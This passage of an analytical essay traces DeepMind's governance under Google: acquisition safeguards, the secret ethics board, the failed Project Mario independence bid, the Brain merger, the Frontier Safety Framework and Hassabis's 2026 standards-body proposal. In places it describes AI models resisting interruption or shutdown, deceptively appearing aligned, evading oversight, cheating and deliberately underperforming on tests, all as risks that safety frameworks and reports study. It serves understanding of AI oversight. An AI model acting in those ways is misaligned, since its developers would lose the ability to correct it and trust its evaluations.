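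Product launches are a poor measure of anyone's view of catastrophe, but the finding is relevant to how long a separate unit is likely to last. An acquirer has a commercial reason to leave a young research laboratory alone, and while it does so, the laboratory can hire its own people and keep its own rules. That reason weakens once the research starts to produce something the acquirer can sell. In AI, the models that sell best are usually also the most capable, so an acquired laboratory may lose its autonomy around the time decisions about dangerous capabilities begin to matter.

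## Safety conditions and the attempt at independence: Google and DeepMind, 2013–2021

DeepMind's founders negotiated over safety before they sold their company, then spent years seeking stronger terms. The contracts remain confidential, so public knowledge of them comes from the founders' public remarks, anonymous sources who spoke to journalists, and *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 history of DeepMind by Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours. Mallaby said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis had disliked the chapter about his long attempt to get DeepMind out of Google, so the book is unlikely to be just Hassabis's own version of events.

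### What each side believed

Well before the sale, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg called AI the number one risk of this century, with an engineered disease close behind. He said this in a 2011 interview for LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. When asked how likely human extinction was within a year of human-level AI, he answered that it might be 5% or 50%, and that nobody had a good estimate. In the experiment by Moskowitz and Bajgier, people who gave narrower ranges tended to get more weight, so an answer as wide as Legg's would have earned him little influence.

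Hassabis was worried too. In about 2012 he visited Elon Musk's rocket factory at SpaceX. According to *The control key* (2023), an article in Time magazine, Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, since machines might become superintelligent and decide to dispose of people. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor it, and a few weeks after the conversation he described the company to Larry Page.

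*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that the founders thought their understanding of the risks made them the right people to build the technology. Hassabis told his employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he considered the best way to keep its work from becoming dangerous. He also hoped to bring the best AI researchers together on a single team, which would have had no competitor to race against. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history mentions that people sometimes compared this idea to the Manhattan Project.

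Page's view is harder to establish, because the accounts of it date from after the sale and the most damning one comes from Musk, who had fallen out with him. Metz and colleagues, who spoke to two of the guests, describe an argument between the two men at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page predicted that people would merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life.

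Musk gave a harsher version under oath in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Musk had an interest in making Google look reckless. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he told the court OpenAI existed because of Page's insult.

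The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* contains an account of Page's opinion that does not depend on Musk. It recounts a conversation in which Page argued passionately that digital life is a desirable next step in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* summarised a Wall Street Journal essay that cites the book and describes people in the AI industry who are untroubled by the idea that AI might push humanity aside. Tegmark's account supports Musk's story in general, but not the remark about extinction.

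If these accounts are accurate, Page and DeepMind's founders disagreed about how bad human extinction would be, as well as how likely it was. Two people who both regard extinction as a disaster can argue about whether the chance is 2% or 10%, and new experiments might settle the argument. But someone who would welcome digital successors to humanity could accept the 10% estimate and still see no reason to slow down. Repeated averaging, as in DeGroot's model, would bring the two sides' estimates together but leave them disagreeing about what to do.

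Google agreed to safety conditions because it wanted DeepMind's researchers, and because in 2014 a promise about AGI required little of Google when nobody was close to building it.

### Choosing a buyer

Hassabis gave up on independence when large companies began to bid for researchers. In 2012, University of Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students auctioned themselves as a group. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won with $44 million. Three unnamed people told Metz and colleagues that, by the end of 2012, Google and Facebook were both trying to buy DeepMind.

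DeepMind's founders insisted on two conditions for selling the company. Nobody could use its technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google.

Accepting less money for the sake of safety shows that a concern about risk is sincere, but safety was only one of the founders' motives. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2017 that Google's offer had not been the best financially and that DeepMind chose it partly because of the promised board. Tallinn also said that he did not know the details of the negotiations.

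Mallaby adds two commercial reasons for selling to Google. Over dinner, Hassabis tested Zuckerberg by mentioning augmented reality and 3D printing, and found him as excited about them as about AI. Hassabis also turned down an offer from Musk, who had no serious computing power. Google had the computers and was also willing to sign the safety conditions. It is unclear how much money the founders would have given up for the conditions alone.

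Mallaby puts the price at £400 million, or $658 million. The $400 million in early reports may have been the figure in pounds, mislabeled as dollars.

### What Google promised

The ethics board is the best-documented safeguard because Hassabis confirmed it publicly. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* reported at the time of the sale that the board was a condition of the deal, but said it was unclear what this meant in practice. Business Insider's *The CEO of Google's £400 million AI startup is going to meet* later described a public event where an audience member told Hassabis that he had "taken the Yankee dollar". Hassabis answered that DeepMind had examined Google carefully before agreeing to sell. Business Insider also reported that Google had created the board but had not announced its members.

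Metz and colleagues called the board that the founders demanded "independent", Tallinn called it "neutral", and Business Insider and Hassabis called it "internal". An internal committee can have outside members, but its owner can usually dissolve it.

The founders also obtained a promise that their technology would not be used for weapons or surveillance. Metz and colleagues report it as a ban on military purposes and name no source for the wording. The wording matters because a ban on military purposes would cover software that schedules army supply lorries, which a ban on weapons would not. But a ban on military purposes might not cover a system that helps the police follow people through a city.

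In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported a further safeguard, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, citing one unnamed person familiar with the transaction. According to 1843, as quoted in 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google*, the two companies signed the agreement in the year before the acquisition. It reportedly prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. The same person said the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. All three founders were rumoured to be on the board.

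Futurism was more cautious than 9to5Google's headline, writing that the safeguards "could" leave AGI with Hassabis's team. It also noted that some of 1843's anonymous sources doubted DeepMind would ever build AGI.

A safeguard of this kind works only if some event triggers it, someone has the right to invoke it, and someone can enforce it against an unwilling owner. The public evidence does not show whether most of these conditions held.

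| Safeguard | Best evidence | What triggers it | Who could invoke it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Hassabis's public confirmation | Unclear; possibly only AGI | Unclear | Nobody known |
| Ban on weapons and surveillance | Metz and colleagues, for military uses | A forbidden use of DeepMind's technology | Probably DeepMind's leaders, if they learned of it | The founders, by threatening to resign, or by suing if the contract named them |
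| Review Agreement | One unnamed person, through 1843 and 9to5Google | DeepMind creates AGI | The ethics board | A court, if someone outside Google's control could bring the case |

The Review Agreement looks like the strongest of the three, but its trigger is a weak point. Suppose DeepMind builds a system that writes software and proves theorems better than almost anyone, but can't run a small business for a month without supervision. DeepMind's founders say the system is AGI and the board now controls it, but Google's managers disagree. Unless the contract defines AGI precisely or names someone to settle the dispute, the disagreement would hold up the board's control when the founders need it. A system could also be dangerous without being AGI, for example if it is unusually good at breaking into computers. The agreement, as 1843 describes it, would not give the board control of that system.

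The agreement also covered only AGI that DeepMind created. If Google Brain had built AGI first, the board would have had no claim on it.

Enforcement is also a problem because, after the sale, Google owned the company on the other side of the contract. A subsidiary can sue its parent in principle, but its directors decide whether to sue, and the parent can replace them. The agreement would have been much stronger if the founders or an outside trustee had signed it in their own names, since Google could not have removed them as parties. Nobody has reported whether they did.

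### The meeting at SpaceX

The ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, almost nineteen months after news of the sale. Three unnamed people told Metz and colleagues that it met in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk and Page, who had quarrelled at the birthday party about a month earlier, both attended.

Musk was an understandable choice because he was rich and famous and took the danger seriously, partly because Hassabis had persuaded him to. But he had also tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and he thought Page's optimism was badly wrong. Around the time of the meeting, he had dinner with several researchers and Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for start-ups. OpenAI grew out of that dinner and launched before the end of the year.

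Mallaby, in a passage that *Book review* quotes, writes that Hassabis was angry with both Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Hassabis had invited them to the meeting in good faith, and in Mallaby's telling they exploited what they learned there about DeepMind's plans "to double-cross him".

Musk may not have needed confidential information to start a competitor. He already distrusted Page and, according to Metz and colleagues, was also angry at losing DeepMind. But the meeting exposed a flaw in the board's design. Overseers need access to a laboratory's plans, which competitors also want, and DeepMind gave that access to people who were free to compete with it.

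The board never became the check on Google that the founders had negotiated. A disagreement about safety had led to a second laboratory, OpenAI, whose launch ended any realistic hope of a single cautious project. Competition between the two laboratories later put pressure on everyone at Google, including those who shared Musk's fears.

### What Hassabis said in public

In January 2016, after OpenAI's launch, DeepMind held a press conference about AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go. The Guardian asked Hassabis whether he would release any information about the ethics board. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he replied. He described it as an internal board that discussed confidential matters. He said its main purpose so far was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened.

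DeepMind had convened a board, but Hassabis's phrase "progressing very well" is hard to reconcile with Mallaby's account of a betrayal. Hassabis may have been describing a failure favorably, or he may have meant a different group that took over after the SpaceX meeting.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an article in MIT Technology Review, described an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, whose names Hassabis expected to disclose "shortly". He said that DeepMind was nowhere near anything worrying. A year later, a spokesperson told The Guardian that the company needed independent experts from outside AI, who would take time to learn the field. But DeepMind still refused to name the board's members or confirm that they had met.

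Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher who argued in *Superintelligence* that advanced AI could destroy humanity, defended the secrecy. He told The Guardian that the board dealt with long-term questions, so doing the job well probably mattered more than doing it quickly. He said he could not think of another small company that had set up such a mechanism when a large one bought it. This is a reasonable defence of a slow start but a less convincing one of concealing the members' names, because outsiders could not check for conflicts of interest like Musk's.

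In October 2017 DeepMind opened its Ethics & Society unit. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, wrote that technologists must take responsibility for the effects of their work. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017) pointed out that the unit was separate from the board Google had promised in 2014, whose members and discussions were still unknown. It also said the board first met in early 2016, several months after the meeting at SpaceX, evidently because Hassabis's brief answer had become the public account.

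### Project Mario

DeepMind's leaders then tried to change who governed the company. Mallaby describes their campaign, called Project Mario, in an excerpt from *The Infinity Machine* that the magazine Colossus published in March 2026.

They proposed a board of nine people: three from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent members. If each company's members voted together, a company opposed by the other would need at least two of the independents to reach a five-vote majority. The two companies could pass anything they agreed on with their six votes, so the independents would decide only disputes between DeepMind and its owner, including any about AI risk.

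Suppose each independent member has the same probability p of siding with DeepMind in a dispute, and they make up their minds separately. DeepMind wins if two or three of them agree with it, so

chance that DeepMind wins = 3p² − 2p³

Under ordinary ownership, DeepMind wins a dispute only when Alphabet lets it. With the independents, it wins half of its disputes if p is 50%, 78% if p is 70%, and 22% if p is 30%. A fairly small difference in who the independents are produces a larger difference in who wins, so the right to appoint them would have been worth contesting.

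The rule for a tied vote would have mattered too. If the companies could not agree on any independent members, the board would have split three against three. That tie would have blocked the release of a powerful system if release needed a majority, but allowed it if blocking needed a majority.

Sundar Pichai, who by then ran Google, objected that AI was central to the company. Alphabet could give a self-driving car business its own board without much effect on Google's search engine, but giving up some control over AI was harder because Alphabet expected to use it in almost everything it sold.

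DeepMind's leaders also prepared to leave Google. Mallaby describes a $5 billion plan to do so, towards which Hoffman pledged $1 billion. According to Mallaby, Hoffman was one of the two men who had double-crossed Hassabis after the SpaceX meeting.

Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google put nearly a billion dollars a year into DeepMind's research. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted a little over five years, and Hoffman's pledge about one. But frontier research was getting more expensive, and an independent DeepMind would have had to pay market prices for computers. Google would presumably have kept the patents, the code and the name. The plan was a credible threat mainly because the researchers could resign, which an acquirer that has paid for people has good reason to fear.

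By 2018 the negotiators had a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points written before the binding contracts. It included $15 billion over ten years. That is $1.5 billion a year, roughly 50% more than the annual spending Mallaby mentions, so DeepMind would have had more money as a partly independent organisation than it had as a subsidiary.

Long-term funding would still have left DeepMind dependent on Alphabet if Alphabet could suspend payments, because it could have overruled the board by threatening to do so. A commitment that Alphabet could not cancel would have protected DeepMind much better, but it would also have obliged Alphabet to spend a decade financing a laboratory whose decisions it might oppose.

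In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The Journal relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Singh (2021) summarised the same report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* and listed a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups among the options DeepMind's leaders had suggested.

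Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. If the executives agreed with each other, they could win any vote, so DeepMind would have to persuade some of them to get a different result. Under Project Mario, Alphabet would have held only three of nine seats.

Google's view of who should govern DeepMind had prevailed, but DeepMind kept some independence in its research for as long as Google allowed it. DeepMind stayed in London, and Google paid for years of work on games and proteins that had little to do with advertising.

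### DeepMind Health's review panel

DeepMind was more open about the oversight of its health division, which worked with British hospitals, than about its main ethics board, which met in secret or not at all. Suleyman, who led DeepMind's applied work, set up a panel of outsiders to review the health division. The panel first met in June 2016 and, according to The Guardian, planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Its members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Eileen Burbidge, who chaired the technology body Tech City UK.

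Suleyman promised that the members would have no contracts or pay and would be free to speak publicly. This avoided two weaknesses of the secret board, because anyone could look up the members and ask about their interests, and a member who disapproved of something could tell the newspapers.

But the panel could not stop anything. Its power was publicity, which lasted only as long as the company kept the panel going. In 2018 DeepMind's health work moved to Google's new health division, and the review panel closed. 9to5Google noted that the move raised fears about data privacy. DeepMind said it had designed the panel for a British unit and that the structure was unlikely to suit a global effort.

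The explanation is plausible, since a handful of British experts might have struggled to review products for hospitals in India or the United States. Google could have solved that by creating a larger panel with the same freedom to publish, but the existing panel had no right to insist on a successor. Moving the work to another part of the company was enough to end the panel's oversight, so nobody had to overrule the reviewers or dispute their findings.

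A board for AGI could fail in the same way as the panel, even though the panel's concern was patient data rather than human extinction. If the board's authority covers systems "built by DeepMind", a manager who moves the team into another division may remove those systems from the board's authority without breaking any promise.

### Google's reasons for refusing

Google had good reasons to resist, some of which would persuade someone very worried about AI. It was paying for the research and supplying the computers. According to 9to5Google, it also used the results to manage energy in its data centres and to adjust the brightness of Android phones. The directors of a listed company would have had to explain to shareholders why outsiders should hold the deciding votes over what might become its most valuable technology.

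In Mallaby's account, Sergey Brin, Google's other co-founder, raised a different objection, that outside panellists serve their own interests. The SpaceX meeting is strong evidence for this, because DeepMind had invited a famous critic of AI to help supervise the company, and within months he was funding a competitor.

Insiders also have interests, however, which weakens Brin's argument. An Alphabet executive whose bonus depends on a successful launch is not a neutral judge of whether the launch is safe. DeepMind's representatives would have wanted to protect their laboratory and their reputations. Project Mario mixed three groups so that none could decide alone. Rules could also have excluded people like Musk, for example by barring members from investing in a competing laboratory for several years. Boards in other industries use similar restrictions.

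There was also a safety argument for keeping DeepMind inside Google. If DeepMind had left, Google would still have wanted advanced AI and would have expanded Google Brain. Two well-funded laboratories once controlled by the same company would then have competed. Independence might have given DeepMind a more careful board, but it might also have made the industry as a whole less careful. Hassabis, who planned for independence, had himself wanted the leading researchers on one team to avoid such a race.

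How serious that drawback was depends on what Google would have done next. If Brain and DeepMind were already competing inside the company, a separation would have changed little. Mallaby describes them as two teams that had competed and disliked each other. But Pichai could order them to cooperate, which he could not have done with an independent DeepMind.

### The founders' verdict

Mallaby reports that Hassabis and Suleyman later concluded that personal influence works better than formal structures. They had more experience with the alternatives than almost anyone.

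An executive's influence has an advantage over a contract, because an executive can respond to events as they happen, while a contract has to anticipate them. The reported terms of 2014 anticipated a moment when DeepMind would create AGI by itself. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged its laboratories, and it became hard to say which systems were DeepMind's. As head of the merged laboratory from 2023, Hassabis had a say over models that the Review Agreement might never have covered.

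Influence is also quicker and less visible than a vote. A trusted adviser can change a plan before anyone announces it, while a board member who opposes a release has to win a public or semi-public fight. Successful influence is therefore hard for outsiders to detect, and Hassabis may have talked Google out of risky decisions that never became public.

Yet the founders' experience supports their conclusion less strongly than it seems to, because they never tried the structure they wanted. The board that met at SpaceX had members with serious conflicts of interest, and the nine-member board never existed. Their experience shows that an acquired team will struggle to obtain a strong structure once the sale is complete, but not that such a structure would have failed.

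Both men also had reasons to find the conclusion attractive. Hassabis went on to run Google's main AI laboratory, and Suleyman later took a senior post at Microsoft. An executive who has lost a fight for formal limits and then accepted a powerful job without them would naturally prefer to believe that the job matters more than the limits. That is a reason to want evidence from someone else, though the belief may still be right.

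*Why I left Google DeepMind* is a discouraging account by a former safety researcher, who describes spending months asking senior people with reputations for caring about AI ethics and safety to defend the company's commitment against autonomous weapons. Nearly all of them declined, and the campaign failed to prevent the military contract that Google signed in April 2026. Personal influence only helps if influential people use it, and an executive who is waiting for a more important occasion can keep waiting indefinitely.

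A formal right changes that calculation because the holder can use it without the owner's goodwill. It can also strengthen informal influence, since a manager listens more carefully to a colleague who could block the launch, even if the colleague never does. DeepMind's founders relied on persuasion backed by the power to refuse. Google conceded most in 2014, when they could still refuse to sell, and went as far as a term sheet after they had prepared to walk away.

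The acquirer can also alter an executive's influence by changing the executive's job. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive and became its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quoted him as saying that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and "help influence what is to come". He also became Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai said in a memo quoted by Euronext that the role would let Hassabis concentrate on shaping the future of AGI. If the founders' theory is right, he may lose very little by giving up daily management.

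*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cited an unnamed engineer who said Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Other employees wondered whether the company would eventually phase him out. Google denied that power was shifting from London to its Californian headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

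Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running the laboratory day to day, as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. He has Hassabis's responsibilities, but he can't take over Hassabis's three-decade reputation or his standing with the staff as a founder. A seat on the nine-member board would have passed to him, along with its vote.

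## The acquired lab's leader in charge: Google DeepMind, 2023–2026

Before 2023, DeepMind's founders could only ask Google for a say over dangerous AI. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain and put one of those founders, Demis Hassabis, in charge of its most advanced models, including models built by people who had never worked for DeepMind. If running the laboratory is enough to make an acquired team's view of risk prevail, Google's actions over the next three years should reflect that view.

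### Why Google merged its laboratories

Google was in a hurry because OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google's rival chatbot, Bard, had drawn complaints about false answers soon after its launch in February 2023. Brain and DeepMind were each training their own large language models, so Google was paying for the same expensive work twice. Silicon UK's *Alphabet To Merge AI Units Deepmind And Google Brain* quoted Sundar Pichai as predicting that a single team using Google's computers would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Pichai also said the new unit would help Google build more capable systems more safely, but he did not explain which aim would take priority if the two conflicted.

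SiliconANGLE's *Google merges its DeepMind and Google Brain AI research groups* (2023) reported that the leadership team included executives from both groups, and that Google was forming a scientific board to oversee the merged unit's research. But DeepMind's people held the higher posts. According to Coinspeaker's *Alphabet Merging Google Brain and DeepMind*, Zoubin Ghahramani of Brain joined a research leadership team under Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's head of research.

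Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Brain and run Google Research, became chief scientist. Two unnamed people told Alba and Love that he was moving out of management, and Daily Research News Online's *Google Merges DeepMind and Brain AI Units* (2023) reported that James Manyika took over Google Research. Dean lost a large staff but got the most important project. The Next Web reported that his first task was to lead work on a series of powerful models that handle several kinds of data, which became Gemini. He reported to Pichai, so Hassabis could not simply give him orders, and Pichai would have to settle any disagreement between the two about a model.

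### Two traditions of safety work

Before the merger, Google's own researchers and DeepMind's had mostly studied different dangers. The Ethical AI team in Google Research, the division that contained Brain, worked on harms that AI was already causing, such as biased decisions about people. In December 2020 its co-leader, Timnit Gebru, left after a dispute over a paper that discussed the bias and energy use of large language models. Google said she had resigned, but she said she had been fired. Dean said the paper did not meet Google's standard for publication.

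DeepMind's AGI safety team studied systems that might escape their designers' control. The team's 2017 paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* introduced small grid-shaped games, each testing for a particular failure. In one game, a program could reach its goal more reliably by first pressing a button that stopped anyone from interrupting it.

Brain had people with similar worries. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah were working there in 2016 when they co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of ways AI systems might go wrong by accident. Both later moved to OpenAI and then helped found Anthropic. By the time of the merger, Brain had lost two of its best-known safety researchers, which made it easier for the joint laboratory to adopt DeepMind's approach.

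DeepMind's approach also had a year's head start in the joint laboratory because Google initially kept its responsible-AI research in Google Research. In April 2024, Pichai announced that those Responsible AI teams would move to Google DeepMind, which put them under Hassabis too.

In April 2025 the laboratory published a long paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose authors included Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. It sorts the dangers of AGI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and concentrates on the first two. Misuse means a person deliberately uses a system to do harm, and misalignment means the system itself pursues something its developers did not intend. The paper proposes that developers address misalignment by first trying to train a model to share their aims and then, as a second line of defence, monitoring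 and restricting it in case the training has failed.

The paper treats harm on the scale of human extinction as possible, as Legg had in 2011. Belief in the danger thus survived the purchase, nine years as a subsidiary and the merger. But Shah, the laboratory's head of AGI safety and alignment, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. He thought it was harder to put safety work into practice amid a company's competing demands than to work out which safety work to do. He also argued that safety advocates should build up expert oversight instead of pursuing commitments and tests before release.

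### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's frontier safety framework is the best evidence that the laboratory's concerns became company policy. Google DeepMind lists four versions. AGORA, a database of AI policies, describes the first two in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. The second version added deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to accept its developers' aims while pursuing others. The third extended safety reviews to models that might resist shutdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025).

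| Version | Date | Main content or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Thresholds for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | An approach to deceptive alignment |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation, and reviews covering resistance to shutdown |
| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Lower thresholds for earlier action, tighter security, and a section on governance |

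Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a critical capability level as the ability level at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, Google tests how close it is to each level. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. When a model crosses that threshold, Google analyses the danger and draws up a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, staff must write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and somebody in the company must agree with it before release.

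Two of the critical levels concern AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the lower level if using it has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the higher level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Google warns that the theft of such a model could be catastrophic if nobody could defend against rapidly improving AI.

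Version 3.1 also includes tracked capability levels, which come earlier and trigger a lighter process. A model reaches the level for "stealth and situational awareness" when it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. That threshold addresses the same fear as the game with the button, and a company worried only about biased or offensive output would have had no reason to write it. Google refers readers to the laboratory's April 2025 paper for safeguards against large-scale misuse and related dangers.

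DeepMind may not deserve all the credit for Google's framework. Anthropic and OpenAI published similar frameworks in 2023, before Google did, and Google cites both companies' work. Governments also pressed for them. Four days after Google published version 1.0, it joined other companies at a summit in Seoul and promised to set risk thresholds. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework that includes their governance practices. Without DeepMind, Google would probably still have a framework by now, but it might give less attention to models that deceive their overseers.

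### What the framework leaves to judgement

Google allows itself to consider what other models can already do, reasoning that releasing its own adds little risk if competitors' models are equally capable and have few safeguards. Suppose the first model able to help people build biological weapons raises the yearly chance of an attack by 1 percentage point, and each later one raises it by 0.1 points. If five companies release such models, the total increase is 1.4 points, yet four of the five can truthfully say their own share is small. The reasoning is sound for any one company, but it lets the least careful developer lower the standard for all the others. Even staff who are very worried about catastrophe could approve a release under this rule.

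The framework is also more permissive about building models than about releasing them. Google requires safeguards against dangerous behaviour before outside releases and high-risk internal uses, but for further development it asks only that the model's files be secure enough. OpenAI's pledge to pause development at its highest risk tier goes further on paper. Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", which gives whoever makes those judgements a great deal of power.

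In version 2.0, Google named three bodies that might review its response plans. Two belonged to the laboratory: the AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, and the Responsibility and Safety Council, chaired by Lila Ibrahim and Helen King. The third was a compliance council in Google's trust and safety organisation. The wording allowed any of them to do the review, so it did not settle what would happen if they disagreed.

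The governance section of version 3.1 refers to "the appropriate governance function" instead of naming a council. The councils may still exist with the same authority, but outsiders can no longer tell from the framework whether Legg's council reviews dangerous models or can stop them. When Hassabis gave up daily management in the summer of 2026, a published rule naming the council would have helped outsiders understand what oversight he was leaving in place.

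Google and its laboratory also share this work publicly. A Google vice-president for trust and safety and a Google DeepMind vice-president for responsibility jointly signed *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026). Shared responsibility can mean that both groups must be satisfied, or that each can leave hard decisions to the other.

### From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon

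Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025. It did not publish a model card, the short report in which a developer describes a model and its tests, until 16 April. Experts complained that the six-page card had too little detail to show whether the model was safe, and that it did not mention the Frontier Safety Framework.

That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about its safety work. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It said it had tested the model thoroughly, with help from outside groups including Britain's AI Security Institute, and had published its report when the model moved beyond the experimental stage.

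The reply answers one charge better than the other. A late report doesn't show that Google skipped the tests, and outside testers had seen the model. But a person who wants to misuse a model can do so on the day it is released, whatever its label. The public could use this one for 22 days without an official account of its dangers. Hassabis ran the laboratory at the time and had publicly warned of extinction two years earlier, but his authority did not prevent Google from launching the model before publishing the report.

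Google handled a more powerful model differently in 2026. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company announced on 30 September that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being. Two weeks later Google published *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), and that month it also released a safety report of more than ninety pages.

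Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter on loss of control that begins on page 63 and runs past page 90. It covers the thresholds for AI research and stealth, the assumptions behind Google's conclusions, whether the model cheats or oversteps its instructions, and whether it might notice that it is being tested and deliberately do badly. Google found that AI was automating some parts of AI research, with people still involved, but was not significantly speeding up the research as a whole.

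Withholding a finished model from paying customers sacrifices revenue, so it is stronger evidence of caution than a long report. The delay is consistent with the view of DeepMind's safety researchers, but Google may also have feared an embarrassing cyberattack or expected government officials to object. Google's internal arguments about the release would show which of these reasons mattered, but they are not public. The contrast with Gemini 2.5 Pro does show that the same laboratory under the same owner can act more cautiously when a model is more dangerous.

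### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

In July 2026, the month before he stepped down as chief executive, Hassabis published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He predicted that AI might have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. He thought people could solve the technical risks, but only if they gave themselves enough "time and space to get this next crucial step right", and he said they were not doing so.

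He proposed a US standards body for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under a government agency's supervision. Technical benchmarks would determine which companies counted as frontier laboratories. At first, these companies would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for dangerous abilities and update its tests regularly. If the danger became serious enough, the body could acquire stronger powers, including coordinating a slowdown among the laboratories.

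Jack Clark of Anthropic welcomed the plan. Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, thought existing laws were enough. Most of the detailed criticism came from people who found the plan too weak:

- Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that Hassabis had no plan for what to do once the body found that a model was dangerous. Soares also complained that the essay said "experts disagree" without explaining that some put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5% and others at 50% or more.
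- Eli Tyre asked whether the body would examine a model that a company never released but used internally to build even more capable AI.
- Peter Wildeford thought a body modelled on FINRA might come under the influence of the companies it regulated. He argued that the government would still need a proper regulator above it.
- Aaron Scher doubted that the body could verify or enforce a slowdown, and wanted an international treaty.
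- Connor Leahy wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence, and opposed giving the industry power to regulate itself.

The most serious gap is the one Tyre asked about. A laboratory could automate much of its own research with a model it didn't intend to sell, and a review tied to release would come too late. Google's framework covers high-risk internal uses, so Hassabis asked less of the industry here than Google says it asks of itself. The possible move to stronger powers answers part of Soares's objection, but only if someone decides in advance what would trigger the move.

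The proposal shows that Hassabis still considered a slowdown a reasonable response to AI risk. It would also give an outside body a decision that he had failed to secure for an independent board inside Alphabet. But publishing it required little sacrifice from Google, because a coordinated slowdown would also hold back its competitors, and a company with delayed models loses less from a pause than one that is ahead. An offer to accept outside inspection of Google's models before any rival did so would have been stronger evidence of what Hassabis was willing to give up.

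### Removing the ban on weapons

Google and part of the laboratory disagreed openly about selling AI to armed forces. The dispute shows who holds decision rights at Google, but not what anyone there believes about catastrophe, because military sales and extinction risk are separate questions. Someone may refuse to work on a drone yet find talk of extinction silly, or think AI will probably kill everyone and still want democracies to have the best weapons.

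Google published its AI Principles in 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract. The principles listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that breaks international norms. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, by the former safety researcher Alex Turner, the principles led Google to drop out of the bidding for a $10 billion military contract that year. Also in 2018, DeepMind, its co-founders and Jeff Dean signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons.

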